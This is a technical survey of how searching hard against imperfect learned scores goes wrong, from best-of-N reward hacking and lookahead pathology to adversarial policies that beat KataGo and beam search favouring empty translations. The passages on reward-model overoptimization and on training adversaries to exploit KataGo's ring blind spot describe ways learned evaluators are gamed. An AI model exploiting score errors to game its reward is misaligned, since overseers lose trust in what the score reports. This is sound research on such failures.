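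Choosing the top-scored candidate can select for error even when the score correlates highly with true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives rough rules for how selective one can be before the score stops being informative among the top candidates. With a correlation of 0.99 and normal errors, the rule allows selecting the top one in about 50 billion. With thicker-tailed errors, the same correlation allows selecting only about the top one in seven (14%). Safely selecting the top 1% with such errors would take a correlation of 0.99995.

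Log posterior weights have an upper limit, since with discrete data neither the prior nor the likelihood can exceed 1. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies true values limited both above and below, under best-of-N, which samples *N* candidates and returns the one with the highest score. With independent normal errors, the expected true value of the returned candidate can approach the maximum as *N* grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail is exponential, it levels off between the average and the maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, so there is a best number of candidates beyond which more search makes the result worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and locates it using the fact that the curve has a single peak.

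Selection can still fail with light-tailed errors if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The errors average zero at every true value, but almost all extreme scores belong to candidates with a true value of at most 1, so a wider search stops finding better candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that if normal errors are largest for the worst candidates, best-of-N can do worse than picking at random. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, the score still ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

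Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this kind of reversal would set in. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the scores in each group are normal, and the incorrect ones have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w than the correct ones (μ_c and σ_c), the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

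*N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Suppose correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1.5 higher than those of incorrect answers. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5, their top score catches up with that of correct answers at about 90 candidates, but if it is 1.25, this takes about 66 million. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether the problem arises in practice.

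A learned score may have larger errors on bad hypotheses. Training on accurate probabilities would give the network more chances to learn to score hypotheses that are often probable than strange ones that almost never are, and a wide search would propose more of the strange ones. But nobody has measured how such a score's errors are distributed inside an inference network.

The closest measurements come from reward models, networks trained to score a language model's answers. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores of two such models looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value.

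*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) suggests that the relative thickness of the error's and the true value's tails mainly determines whether optimizing a measure helps or harms, though its proofs cover only specific distributions. The cases with unequal errors show that this rule requires the error to be independent of the true value. Without independence, even the effect of a thicker error tail can reverse. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct an example in which large errors go with low true values. Selection then drives the true value toward its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

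Best-of-N selection can still work well when judged by its win rate, a measure based on comparing answers in pairs. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that it is optimal by this measure under mild conditions if *N* is well chosen, though too large an *N* can still do harm. A win rate would leave out too much for an inference network, however, because choosing a better hypothesis than a rival would is of limited use if the network then gives it twelve times the right weight.

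Tests that choose among only a few candidates can miss errors in the highest scores. Gui and colleagues show that if a score is faulty only for the top 0.1% of candidates, the fault can change the expected true value of the chosen candidate by at most 1% of the range of true values when choosing among 10 candidates, and by at most 63% when choosing among 1,000. Rescaling or compressing the scores would not help, because the choice depends only on their order.

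## When deeper search makes decisions worse

Searching further ahead with an imperfect evaluator can lead to worse decisions, even if the evaluator is just as accurate at the greater depth. Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently discovered this effect, called lookahead pathology, around 1980 in models of game-playing programs. It involves errors that grow as scores pass up through several levels of a search, whereas the selection effect in the previous section arises among candidates at a single level.

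Game programs of that time chose their moves by minimax. They explored lines of play to a fixed depth, scored the positions there with an evaluator, and worked backward, assuming that each player always makes the move that scores best for them. Beal hoped to show that these backed-up scores are more reliable than direct evaluations. His model gave the opposite result, which he called "disappointing", as Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in an infinite class of game trees, the choice of move becomes more random as the search deepens, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

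### How errors grow from level to level

In one model game, every position has two moves, the length is fixed and there are no draws. A position is won if the player who has just moved into it can force a win. The opponent moves next, so the position is won only if both of the opponent's moves lead to positions lost for the opponent. Each final position is won or lost at random, independently of the others.

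If a fraction *w* of positions are won at one level, the fraction at the level above is (1 − *w*)². The two fractions are equal only if *w* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. With any other fraction, the same player would win nearly every long game, so the model uses 0.382 at every level.

Let α be the chance that the evaluator labels a won position lost, and β the chance that it labels a lost position won. Minimax labels a position won when both its successors are labeled lost. A won position has two lost successors, and an error on either makes the label wrong, so the chance of error is about 2β. A lost position has at least one won successor. In 76% of cases it has exactly one, and the label is wrong if the evaluator mislabels that one. In the other 24% the evaluator would have to mislabel both, which is rare, so the chance of error is about 0.76α.

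Over two levels, each kind of error is multiplied by 2 × 0.76, or about 1.53, which is about 1.24 per level. Ten levels multiply it by 8.3, so an error of 1% becomes about 8% (the exact figure is 7.4%, because the approximation ignores squared terms). When one move wins and the other loses, the chance of picking the wrong one is the average of α and β. A program is right 99% of the time if it evaluates the two moves directly, about 93% if it looks ten levels beyond them, and only 68% if it looks 20 levels beyond. At 30 levels, minimax gives nearly every position the same label, and the program has to choose at random.

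The same thing happens in a playable game devised by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 with probability 0.382 and 0 otherwise. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half, the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. If it is a 1, whoever moved last wins. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) scored each position by the number of 1s on the board. With 14 moves left, a search one move deep found the winning move 60.1% of the time, compared with 50.1% for a search 12 moves deep.

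That result is surprising because the evaluator becomes much more accurate near the end of the game, and the deeper search scores positions two moves from the end. When the program chooses directly between two such positions, it is right 94.7% of the time, but passing their scores through twelve levels of minimax reduces its accuracy to chance.

In the simple model, the evaluator's errors would have to shrink by 19% per level for deeper search to do no worse than shallower search. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) reports a stricter condition from Pearl's analysis of a wide class of evaluators, in which the error has to fall by more than 50% with each additional level.

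### Why chess programs gain from depth

Chess programs became stronger by searching deeper, so chess must differ from these models in some relevant way. Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, argued in 1982 that neighbouring positions in real games have related values. For example, a player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead after either of two quiet moves.

The arithmetic above shows why this helps. Two levels of search multiply errors by twice the share of lost positions that have exactly one won successor, so errors grow only if that share is more than half. In the model it is 76%. If successors tend to be won or lost together, the share is lower, and a minimax error usually requires two misjudged positions.

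Nau tested this with a variant of Pearl's game. Each branch of the game tree adds or subtracts 1 at random, and the final square is a 1 if the total is positive, so positions that share most of their history have similar prospects. With the same evaluator and 14 moves left, searching 12 moves deep instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 87.7% to 98.1%.

Early endings also help. Pearl found that the pathology disappears if some lines of play end at random at every level of the tree, as happens in chess when a player falls into a trap. A deeper search then reaches some finished games, whose results it doesn't have to estimate. But the evaluator has to recognize these endings. In *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology*, Abramson (1985) found no pathology with an evaluator that recognizes the greater density of forced wins deeper in the tree.

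Another explanation is that the early models misrepresented the errors, usually by treating positions as simply won or lost. Luštrek (2007), in *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih*, gave positions real-numbered values instead and found no pathology, even though neighbouring values were independent. Minimax narrows the range of values as it backs them up, so values deeper in the tree are more spread out, and an error of a given size less often makes a win look like a loss. Lustrek, Gams and Bratko (2005) argue in *Why Minimax Works* that this fall in the error rate eliminates the pathology without requiring any other property of the game.

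Narrowing causes trouble if the evaluator has only a few distinct scores, because after some levels only two are left and the model behaves like the original. This happens sooner when there are many moves per position. In Pearl's game with seven moves left, Nau found that searching five moves deep instead of one raised accuracy from 76.2% to 81.1% when there were two moves per position, but lowered it from 59.4% to 53.8% when there were five per position. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues concluded that the pathology is strongest with many moves per position, weakly related values and few distinct scores.

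Search pathology may also occur to some extent in real games. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* argues that every game that both players can win should have some regions where shallower search is better. *Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022), which presents a Pokémon-playing program, calls all of that game's trees pathological. Each extra turn of lookahead requires new guesses about the opponent's choice, the opponent's hidden information and the game's random numbers, and later guesses build on earlier ones.

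Changing how scores are backed up can also remove the pathology. Nau treated each evaluation as the probability of a win and multiplied probabilities up the tree, instead of taking the best or worst score. In Pearl's game, this avoided the pathology and chose the right move significantly more often than minimax did. In a tournament of 3,200 games, however, the new procedure won only marginally more games than minimax.

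### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, averages scores instead of taking maximums and minimums. In the standard version, called UCT, each step follows the moves with the highest total of average score so far and a bonus for being seldom tried. It then adds one new position to the tree, evaluates it, and includes the result in the averages along the path. With enough time, UCT converges on the best move.

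It can still get worse before then. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built synthetic games to study this. In a position that the player to move can win, one move always preserves the win, and each of the others turns it into a loss with a probability called the critical rate. They based the evaluations on the distribution of scores that the chess engine Stockfish gives to won and lost positions.

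The experiments used 500 games for each combination of settings, each game 50 moves deep, and searches of 10 to 100,000 steps. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the exploration bonus, the number of moves per position or the evaluator. At 0.9, this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large bonus. At 0.5, it almost never happened. Deeper search also made ordinary minimax's decisions worse in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This fits the earlier arithmetic for two moves per position, where the critical rate is the share of positions with exactly one winning move and errors grow when it is above 0.5. The evaluator had many distinct scores, so a fine-grained score does not guarantee that deeper search will avoid this problem.

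Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that UCT can fail with a perfect evaluator if the critical rate is 1 and the exploration bonus is large enough to spread the search evenly over the tree. If each position has two moves, all positions one level below the winning move are won for the player choosing, as are half of those one level below the losing move. The gap between these shares halves with each further level, to 0.1 percentage points ten levels down. An even search spends most of its steps at the deepest levels, so the averages for the two moves become almost identical. At a critical rate of 0.5, the gap after ten levels would still be 5.6 percentage points.

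The proof requires a very large bonus, with a constant of at least 330 for a search of 100 positions, whereas typical values are around 1. In the experiments, however, pathology often appeared well below that bound. How far this applies to real games is less clear. The critical rate was above 0.9 in 40–50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, but they did not test whether UCT gets worse with more search in chess. UCT showed little or no pathology in Pearl's game, which they could run only at small sizes.

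### Search without an opponent

A search over hypotheses has no opponent, so it most closely resembles single-agent search, such as finding a route across a map. In *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* (2003), Bulitko and colleagues showed that deeper lookahead can reduce the chance of choosing the best action in single-agent search too, even when the evaluator never overestimates the distance to the goal and its estimates are consistent from one state to the next.

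*Thinking Too Much*, by Luštrek and Bulitko, reports the largest test, which used 1,000 route-finding problems on maps from a commercial computer game. The program looked between one and ten moves ahead, went to the most promising place it could see, and searched again. At least one of the nine increases in depth led to a longer route in 92.8% of the problems, but five or more did so in only 4.2%.

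Much of this came from the particular algorithm. It corrects its distance estimates as it travels, and shallow searches benefit more from the corrections. It also searches less often when it looks further ahead. When Luštrek and Bulitko made it search after every move, the share of problems with any such increase fell to 39.8%. They also checked individual places on the map, without the corrections, and found that searching deeper turned a right choice into a wrong one at only 3.9% of them.

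Another of their explanations, the selection effect from the previous section, applies directly to hypotheses. The more places a search considers, the further below the truth its lowest distance estimate is likely to be. The program never overestimates a distance. If it never underestimated one instead, it would favour the accurate estimates. The evidence on whether this would help is mixed. Luštrek found that optimistic estimates reduced the pathology in synthetic trees, while work on the eight-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, found that pessimistic ones prevented it.

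### What a search over hypotheses would have in common with these cases

An internal search might build its hypotheses in steps, scoring partial ones by the completions it reaches. Without an opponent, the growth rate of 1.24 would not apply, but errors could grow faster. Suppose that each step offers two options, that the search keeps a partial hypothesis if the score approves any of its completions, and that the score wrongly approves 1% of bad completions, independently. A partial hypothesis with ten steps left has 1,024 completions, so even if all of them were bad, the search would keep it 99.997% of the time. In a game, the opponent's choices would prevent some of these errors.

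Score errors would usually not be independent. Hypotheses that share most of their parts often have similar posterior weights and similar score errors, which slows the growth. But if the score overrates a shared part, it overrates every completion that contains it, and searching deeper among those completions won't reveal the mistake. This similarity would be weakest for hypotheses written as computer programs, where changing one symbol can reduce the likelihood to almost nothing. Such cases resemble a game with a critical rate near 1.

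Scores would probably become more accurate with depth, since a complete hypothesis can be compared with the data more fully than a fragment can. In Pearl's game, a similar improvement was not enough to stop deeper search from making decisions worse. Contradictions would act like early endings in a game, because the search can safely drop a partial hypothesis if the data rule it out and the score reflects this.

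The way the search combines scores may matter most. The true posterior weight of a partial hypothesis is the sum of its completions' weights, not the largest of them. If each branch had 1,024 equally probable completions, and their log weights had independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the sum would be about 1.65 times too high. This factor would vary by only about 4% between branches, so their ranking would hardly change. The highest single weight would be about 26 times too high, and that factor would vary by about 40%. Training on accurate probabilities should favour adding the weights, but a network with little computation available might keep only the maximum.

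## Search with learned values in games and planning

Many game-playing and planning programs run their search in ordinary code but rank the options with a learned value. Researchers can compare that value with the reward the program later collects, an exact solver's answer, or a measurement, so they can quantify score errors that would be hidden in an internal search.

### Overestimation in Q-learning

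Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. After an action brings a reward *r* and a new state *s′*, the algorithm moves its estimate toward the target

*r* + γ · max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The same estimates both pick the best action and supply its value, so the target tends to be too high, for the reasons given earlier for any maximum over noisy scores. In Q-learning the error also spreads, because the inflated target trains Q(*s*, *a*), which then enters the maximum for earlier states. If every step added an overestimate of just 0.01, a γ of 0.99 would let the total build up to about 1.

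van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that this doesn't require random or independent errors. Suppose a state has *m* equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of *C*. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(*C*/(*m* − 1)). The typical excess is larger. With ten actions and independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, it averages 0.82.

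They also fitted curves to exact values at a handful of points. Although these values had no noise, the highest of ten fitted curves lay above the true values almost everywhere. A more flexible curve, which passed through all the points, had larger errors between them.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from the screen, overestimated its values in all 49 games that van Hasselt and colleagues tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates became extreme, and DQN's game score fell as the estimates rose. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated its values.

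Double Q-learning, proposed by van Hasselt in 2010, trains two sets of estimates on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value, which applies the earlier remedy of re-evaluating the winner on independent data. For DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues used a version that takes less computation, Double DQN, in which the second set comes from an older copy of the same network. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When games started from positions that a human expert had reached, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, which dropped from 63% to 21% in the first test.

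An older copy of a network shares many of its errors, so some overestimation remains. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trained two sets of estimates, each using the other to value the actions it chooses. The method reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 games.

An inference network trained on simulated data would not have this feedback loop, because the simulator supplies the hypothesis that produced each dataset. The loop could come back if developers trained a score for partial hypotheses on the network's own highest-scoring completions.

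### Strong Go programs and their blind spots

Search with learned values has produced superhuman play despite errors of this kind. AlphaZero and its successors guide Monte Carlo tree search with a probability for each move (the move prior) and a value, the same two learned outputs as Leela Chess Zero's network. MuZero, which also learns its own model of the game, matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, reports that search beat the move prior alone throughout training in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, and that longer searches added far more strength in Go than in Atari.

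KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, also plays much better with search. Its best network of 2022 was comparable to a top-100 European player without search, and much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits per move (roughly, positions examined).

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it loses to human amateurs. It wins by reaching positions with large ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it loses the group.

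More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The likely explanation is the same as for hypotheses that share an overrated part: most positions the search examines contain the same ring, so the value network gives them all inaccurate values unless the search reaches the capture.

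The obvious remedy is to train on the misjudged positions. From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its practice games from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won almost no games against the new networks, but adversaries trained further against them started winning again.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied this defence and two others. One alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives win rates for adversaries trained against each version or a close variant of it. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' results page, *Adversarial policies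 in Go*.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on example positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on example positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on example positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |
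| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences made attacks harder. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the nine-round program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The defenses worked much better against known attacks than against new ones. The nine-round program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but new variants of the same ring still beat it. Humans find these variants much alike and equally easy to handle. Training had corrected the value for the examples it covered, but little of the correction carried over to similar positions. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against itself.

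A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers may do better against the adversary. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, starting games from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The existing adversary won 24% of these games, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. But they did not retrain the adversary against the new network, and in Tseng and colleagues' experiments, retrained adversaries defeated each defence.

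Ordinary matches can hide such weaknesses in other games too. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes card-game agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The paper attributes the more robust agent's advantage to search, though only one such opponent was trained for each agent.

Learned values also go wrong without an adversary. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, checked small AlphaZero-style programs against exact solvers. In Connect Four, their program chose a move the solver considered best 78.5% of the time in its own games, but only 58.9% of the time in 56 randomly generated positions. (The solver prefers faster wins, so some of the other moves may have won too.)

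In Chomp, a game of removing squares from a grid, the program matched the solver on 47.4% of moves on a 10×11 board. With the solver's answers added to its training, it played all 60 test games perfectly but still missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions. Perfect play may never reach such positions, so training on it would not correct these mistakes.

Kong and colleagues also found that in 14% of the Connect Four training positions that the solver rated as lost, the player to move went on to win because the opponent played badly. A value function trained on game results therefore learns from lost positions mislabeled as wins.

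An internal search over hypotheses would normally optimize against its score much less than the Go adversary did, since that adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train. A search that tries a few dozen candidates for one query is unlikely to find such a rare error by chance. The exception is a network that has learned to propose high-scoring candidates, since it would have had millions of training queries in which to find such errors.

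### Where MuZero's model can be trusted

MuZero plans without knowing the rules of its environment. Its learned model predicts rewards, values and move probabilities for a sequence of actions, and the search runs inside that model. At each step the search follows the action with the highest

Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* · P(*a* | *s*) · √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

Q(*s*, *a*) is the average value found so far, and P(*a* | *s*) is the move prior. N(*s*) is the number of times the search has tried any action from state *s*, N(*s*, *a*) is the number of times it has tried action *a* there, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. An action with a low prior gets only a small bonus from that term, so the search seldom tries it unless its average value is already high.

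He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurate MuZero's learned model is for behaviour different from what it was trained on. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned.

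The error for the agent's own behaviour was close to zero over a step or two and grew with the length of the sequence. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. Searching harder in such a model may not find a better policy, because the model doesn't give that policy a higher value.

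To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the move prior with equal probabilities for all actions and removed the value network, so that only the model's quality would matter. With equal probabilities, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search using the true rules.

With the learned prior restored, planning improved on the prior's own choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The gains were modest compared with those from a search that used the true rules. In Cart Pole, the prior kept the search to sequences that the model predicted more accurately, which may explain why it helps.

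The move prior directs the search to promising moves, which is usually seen as a way to save time. In MuZero it also keeps the search where the model's errors are small. The complete MuZero system, with its value network, played substantially better than its prior alone in all three games. So the weakness He and colleagues found is compatible with MuZero's success, as long as the search stays close to what the agent already does.

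### Designs that fool a learned predictor

Engineers sometimes have measured results for a fixed set of designs and cannot test new ones while searching for a better one. They commonly train a network to predict a design's quality, then adjust a design step by step to raise the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that when valid designs are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, the network's overestimates lead this search toward poor or invalid designs.

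The comparison covered seven tasks, including the design of proteins, DNA sequences, superconductors and simulated robots. Each method proposed 128 designs and was judged by its best one. On one robot-body task, the best design in the training data scored 0.565, while the best designs from plain optimization averaged 0.293. Another optimizer's best designs averaged 1.214, so much better designs existed.

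Training several predictors and optimizing their average raised the result to 0.445, and optimizing the lowest of their predictions raised it to 0.479. Both results were still worse than the best design already in the data. However, plain optimization did well on a DNA-binding task, reaching 0.977 when the best example in the data scored 0.439.

Trabucco and colleagues' own method changes how the predictor *f* learns. Its training loss is

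½ · E[(*f*(*x*) − *y*)²] + α · (E[*f*(*x*\*)] − E[*f*(*x*)])

The first term is the ordinary squared error on designs *x* with measured quality *y*. To get the designs *x*\* in the second term, the method starts from known designs and takes 50 steps in the direction that raises the current prediction. A later search would be likely to find these designs, and the loss pushes their scores down while keeping the scores of known designs up. The weight α sets how strongly it does so. If α is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search can't move away from the known designs.

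Under several assumptions about the network and the true quality, a large enough α guarantees that the predictions for designs found this way are, on average, no higher than their true quality. In the experiments, the conservative method was the only one that beat the best known design on all seven tasks. Its normalized average score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain optimization and 0.852 for the averaged predictors. It scored slightly lower than plain optimization where plain optimization already worked, as on the DNA-binding task, where the conservative method reached 0.945.

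### What these protections would cost in inference

The two protections that recur in these results are MuZero's move prior, which keeps the search near familiar candidates, and the conservative predictor, which lowers the score where data are sparse. An inference network could learn either protection, for instance by proposing mainly the kinds of hypothesis that were often right in training.

Both suit a task that needs only one good option. A posterior has to cover every hypothesis, and an unfamiliar one is not necessarily improbable. Lowering the network's score for a hypothesis merely because it is unfamiliar avoids a possible overestimate by deliberately underestimating it.

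In the earlier drug example, suppose hypothesis B, under which the drug is probably toxic, is of an unfamiliar kind, and a cautious score puts it 2 bits too low. Its probability falls from 28% to 9%, and the estimated chance that the drug is toxic falls from 26% to 9%, so the cautious score makes the network underestimate the drug's risk.

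## Search over text with model probabilities and verifiers

Machine translation is the closest natural experiment for a search that ranks hypotheses by a learned probability. A translation model learns to assign a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. Its usual training loss is strictly proper, meaning the expected loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. An inference network would be trained with the same kind of loss, over hypotheses instead of translations. Yet when researchers searched more thoroughly for the most probable translation, the translations they found were often worse.

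### Wider beams and empty translations

A translation model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including a final token that ends the sentence. There are too many possible translations to compare, so most programs use beam search. They keep a fixed number (the beam size) of the most probable partial translations, extend each by one token, and again keep only the most probable.

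In older statistical systems, a larger beam typically improved translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested neural systems for eight language pairs and found that the best beam size ranged from 4 to about 30. Larger beams reduced quality in almost every case, mainly because the translations became too short. Dividing each log probability by the length of the translation moved the best size to between 30 and 50 for most pairs, but quality still fell at larger sizes.

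*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) reports that raising the beam size from 10 to 1,000 in a Russian–English system lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, by more than 20 points. At the larger size, the system returned nothing for 37.3% of sentences. Adding a bonus for each word, tuned at that beam size, raised quality to slightly above its original level.

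*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) replaced beam search with exact search. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search can safely drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one. It found the most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences, and for 51.8% of them that translation was the empty string. BLEU fell from 30.3 with a beam of 10 to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had kept its translations usable by missing the most probable one in 57.7% of cases.

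The highest-scoring translation was empty most often for long sentences, including almost all those above 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Ruling out very short outputs helped only a little, because many of the new highest-scoring translations were barely longer than the minimum. But when Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. The model ranked translations of the same length well, and its serious errors came from comparing translations of different lengths.

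### How an empty output gets a high score

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) found two causes of these errors. Their training data contained no empty translations, so a well-trained model should have given them almost no probability.

Label smoothing, a common adjustment to the training loss, is one reason a translation model can score an empty output above a good translation. Instead of training the model to give the correct token a probability of 100%, developers aim for about 90% and spread the rest over all other tokens. The adjusted loss is no longer lowest at the true probabilities. Each token of a good translation becomes slightly less probable, and these reductions add up over a long sentence. For German–English, smoothing lowered the log probability of a typical 20-word translation from about −8.0 to −10.2, but lowered that of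 the empty output only from −8.9 to −9.4, which put the empty output ahead.

*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) points out that Stahlberg and Byrne's settings imply label smoothing, so their result does not come from a purely proper loss. Still, smoothing explains only part of the problem. When Shi and colleagues trained without it and used a beam of 512, the share of empty German–English translations fell from 52.5% to 43.0%.

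The second cause was that every sentence ends with the same token. The model has to make this token probable at many positions, and some of that probability spreads to the first position, where the token never occurs in training. Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token. This reduced the share of empty translations to 2.5%, even though the ordinary words still had label smoothing, and lowered the log probability of an empty output from −9.4 to −30.7. Removing the less common sentence lengths from the English–German training data, which made lengths more predictable, also reduced the share, from 42.5% to 1.0%.

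The comparison suggests that the original model overrated the empty output by some 20 nats, yet this huge score error hardly affected the loss. Without smoothing, the German–English model gave the empty output a probability of about one in 7,600. If the true probability is close to zero, the mistake adds roughly 0.00013 nats to the loss on each sentence, out of about 8 nats for a 20-word translation. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct the error, but a search for the maximum finds it in nearly half the sentences.

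Newer systems may be less affected. *Salute the Classic* (2024) fine-tuned a large language model to translate from German to English. Larger beams made its output closer in wording to the human translations but barely changed how well it matched the meaning.

### A good distribution with a bad most probable output

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that when a model's most probable translation is empty, this is stronger evidence against choosing the most probable output than against the model. They sampled translations according to the model's probabilities and compared them with human translations. The samples matched the human translations reasonably well in length, word choice and word order. Beam search outputs matched less well and were usually too short.

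Empty translations were rare among the samples. Depending on the language pair, between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences had at least one empty translation in 1,000 samples, and those that did had 1.2 on average. The models also spread probability thinly over many translations. For the same sentences, the distinct translations in 1,000 samples together held only 16% to 58% of the total probability on average. The most probable translation can therefore have a tiny probability, so knowing which translation it is tells us little about the rest of the distribution.

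Single randomly sampled translations still scored below beam search on average. Eikema and Aziz improved on this by drawing 30 samples and choosing the one most similar to the others. This method beat beam search for the language pairs with little training data, but not for German and English.

The most probable output can be bad even if every probability is correct. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example in which a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples are one of ten bad outputs. Each good abstract has a probability of at most about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, so a bad output is the most probable one unless the bad fraction is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model would produce a bad output about once in a trillion samples, but an exact search for the most probable output would return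 one every time.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. The share of prompts with an empty most probable response was 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned on complete responses. As in translation, the problem was worst where many different outputs were acceptable.

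Choosing the most probable text can also help. Suppose a model learns perfectly from 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Its most probable story has no spelling mistakes, while only about one sample in 38,000 has none.

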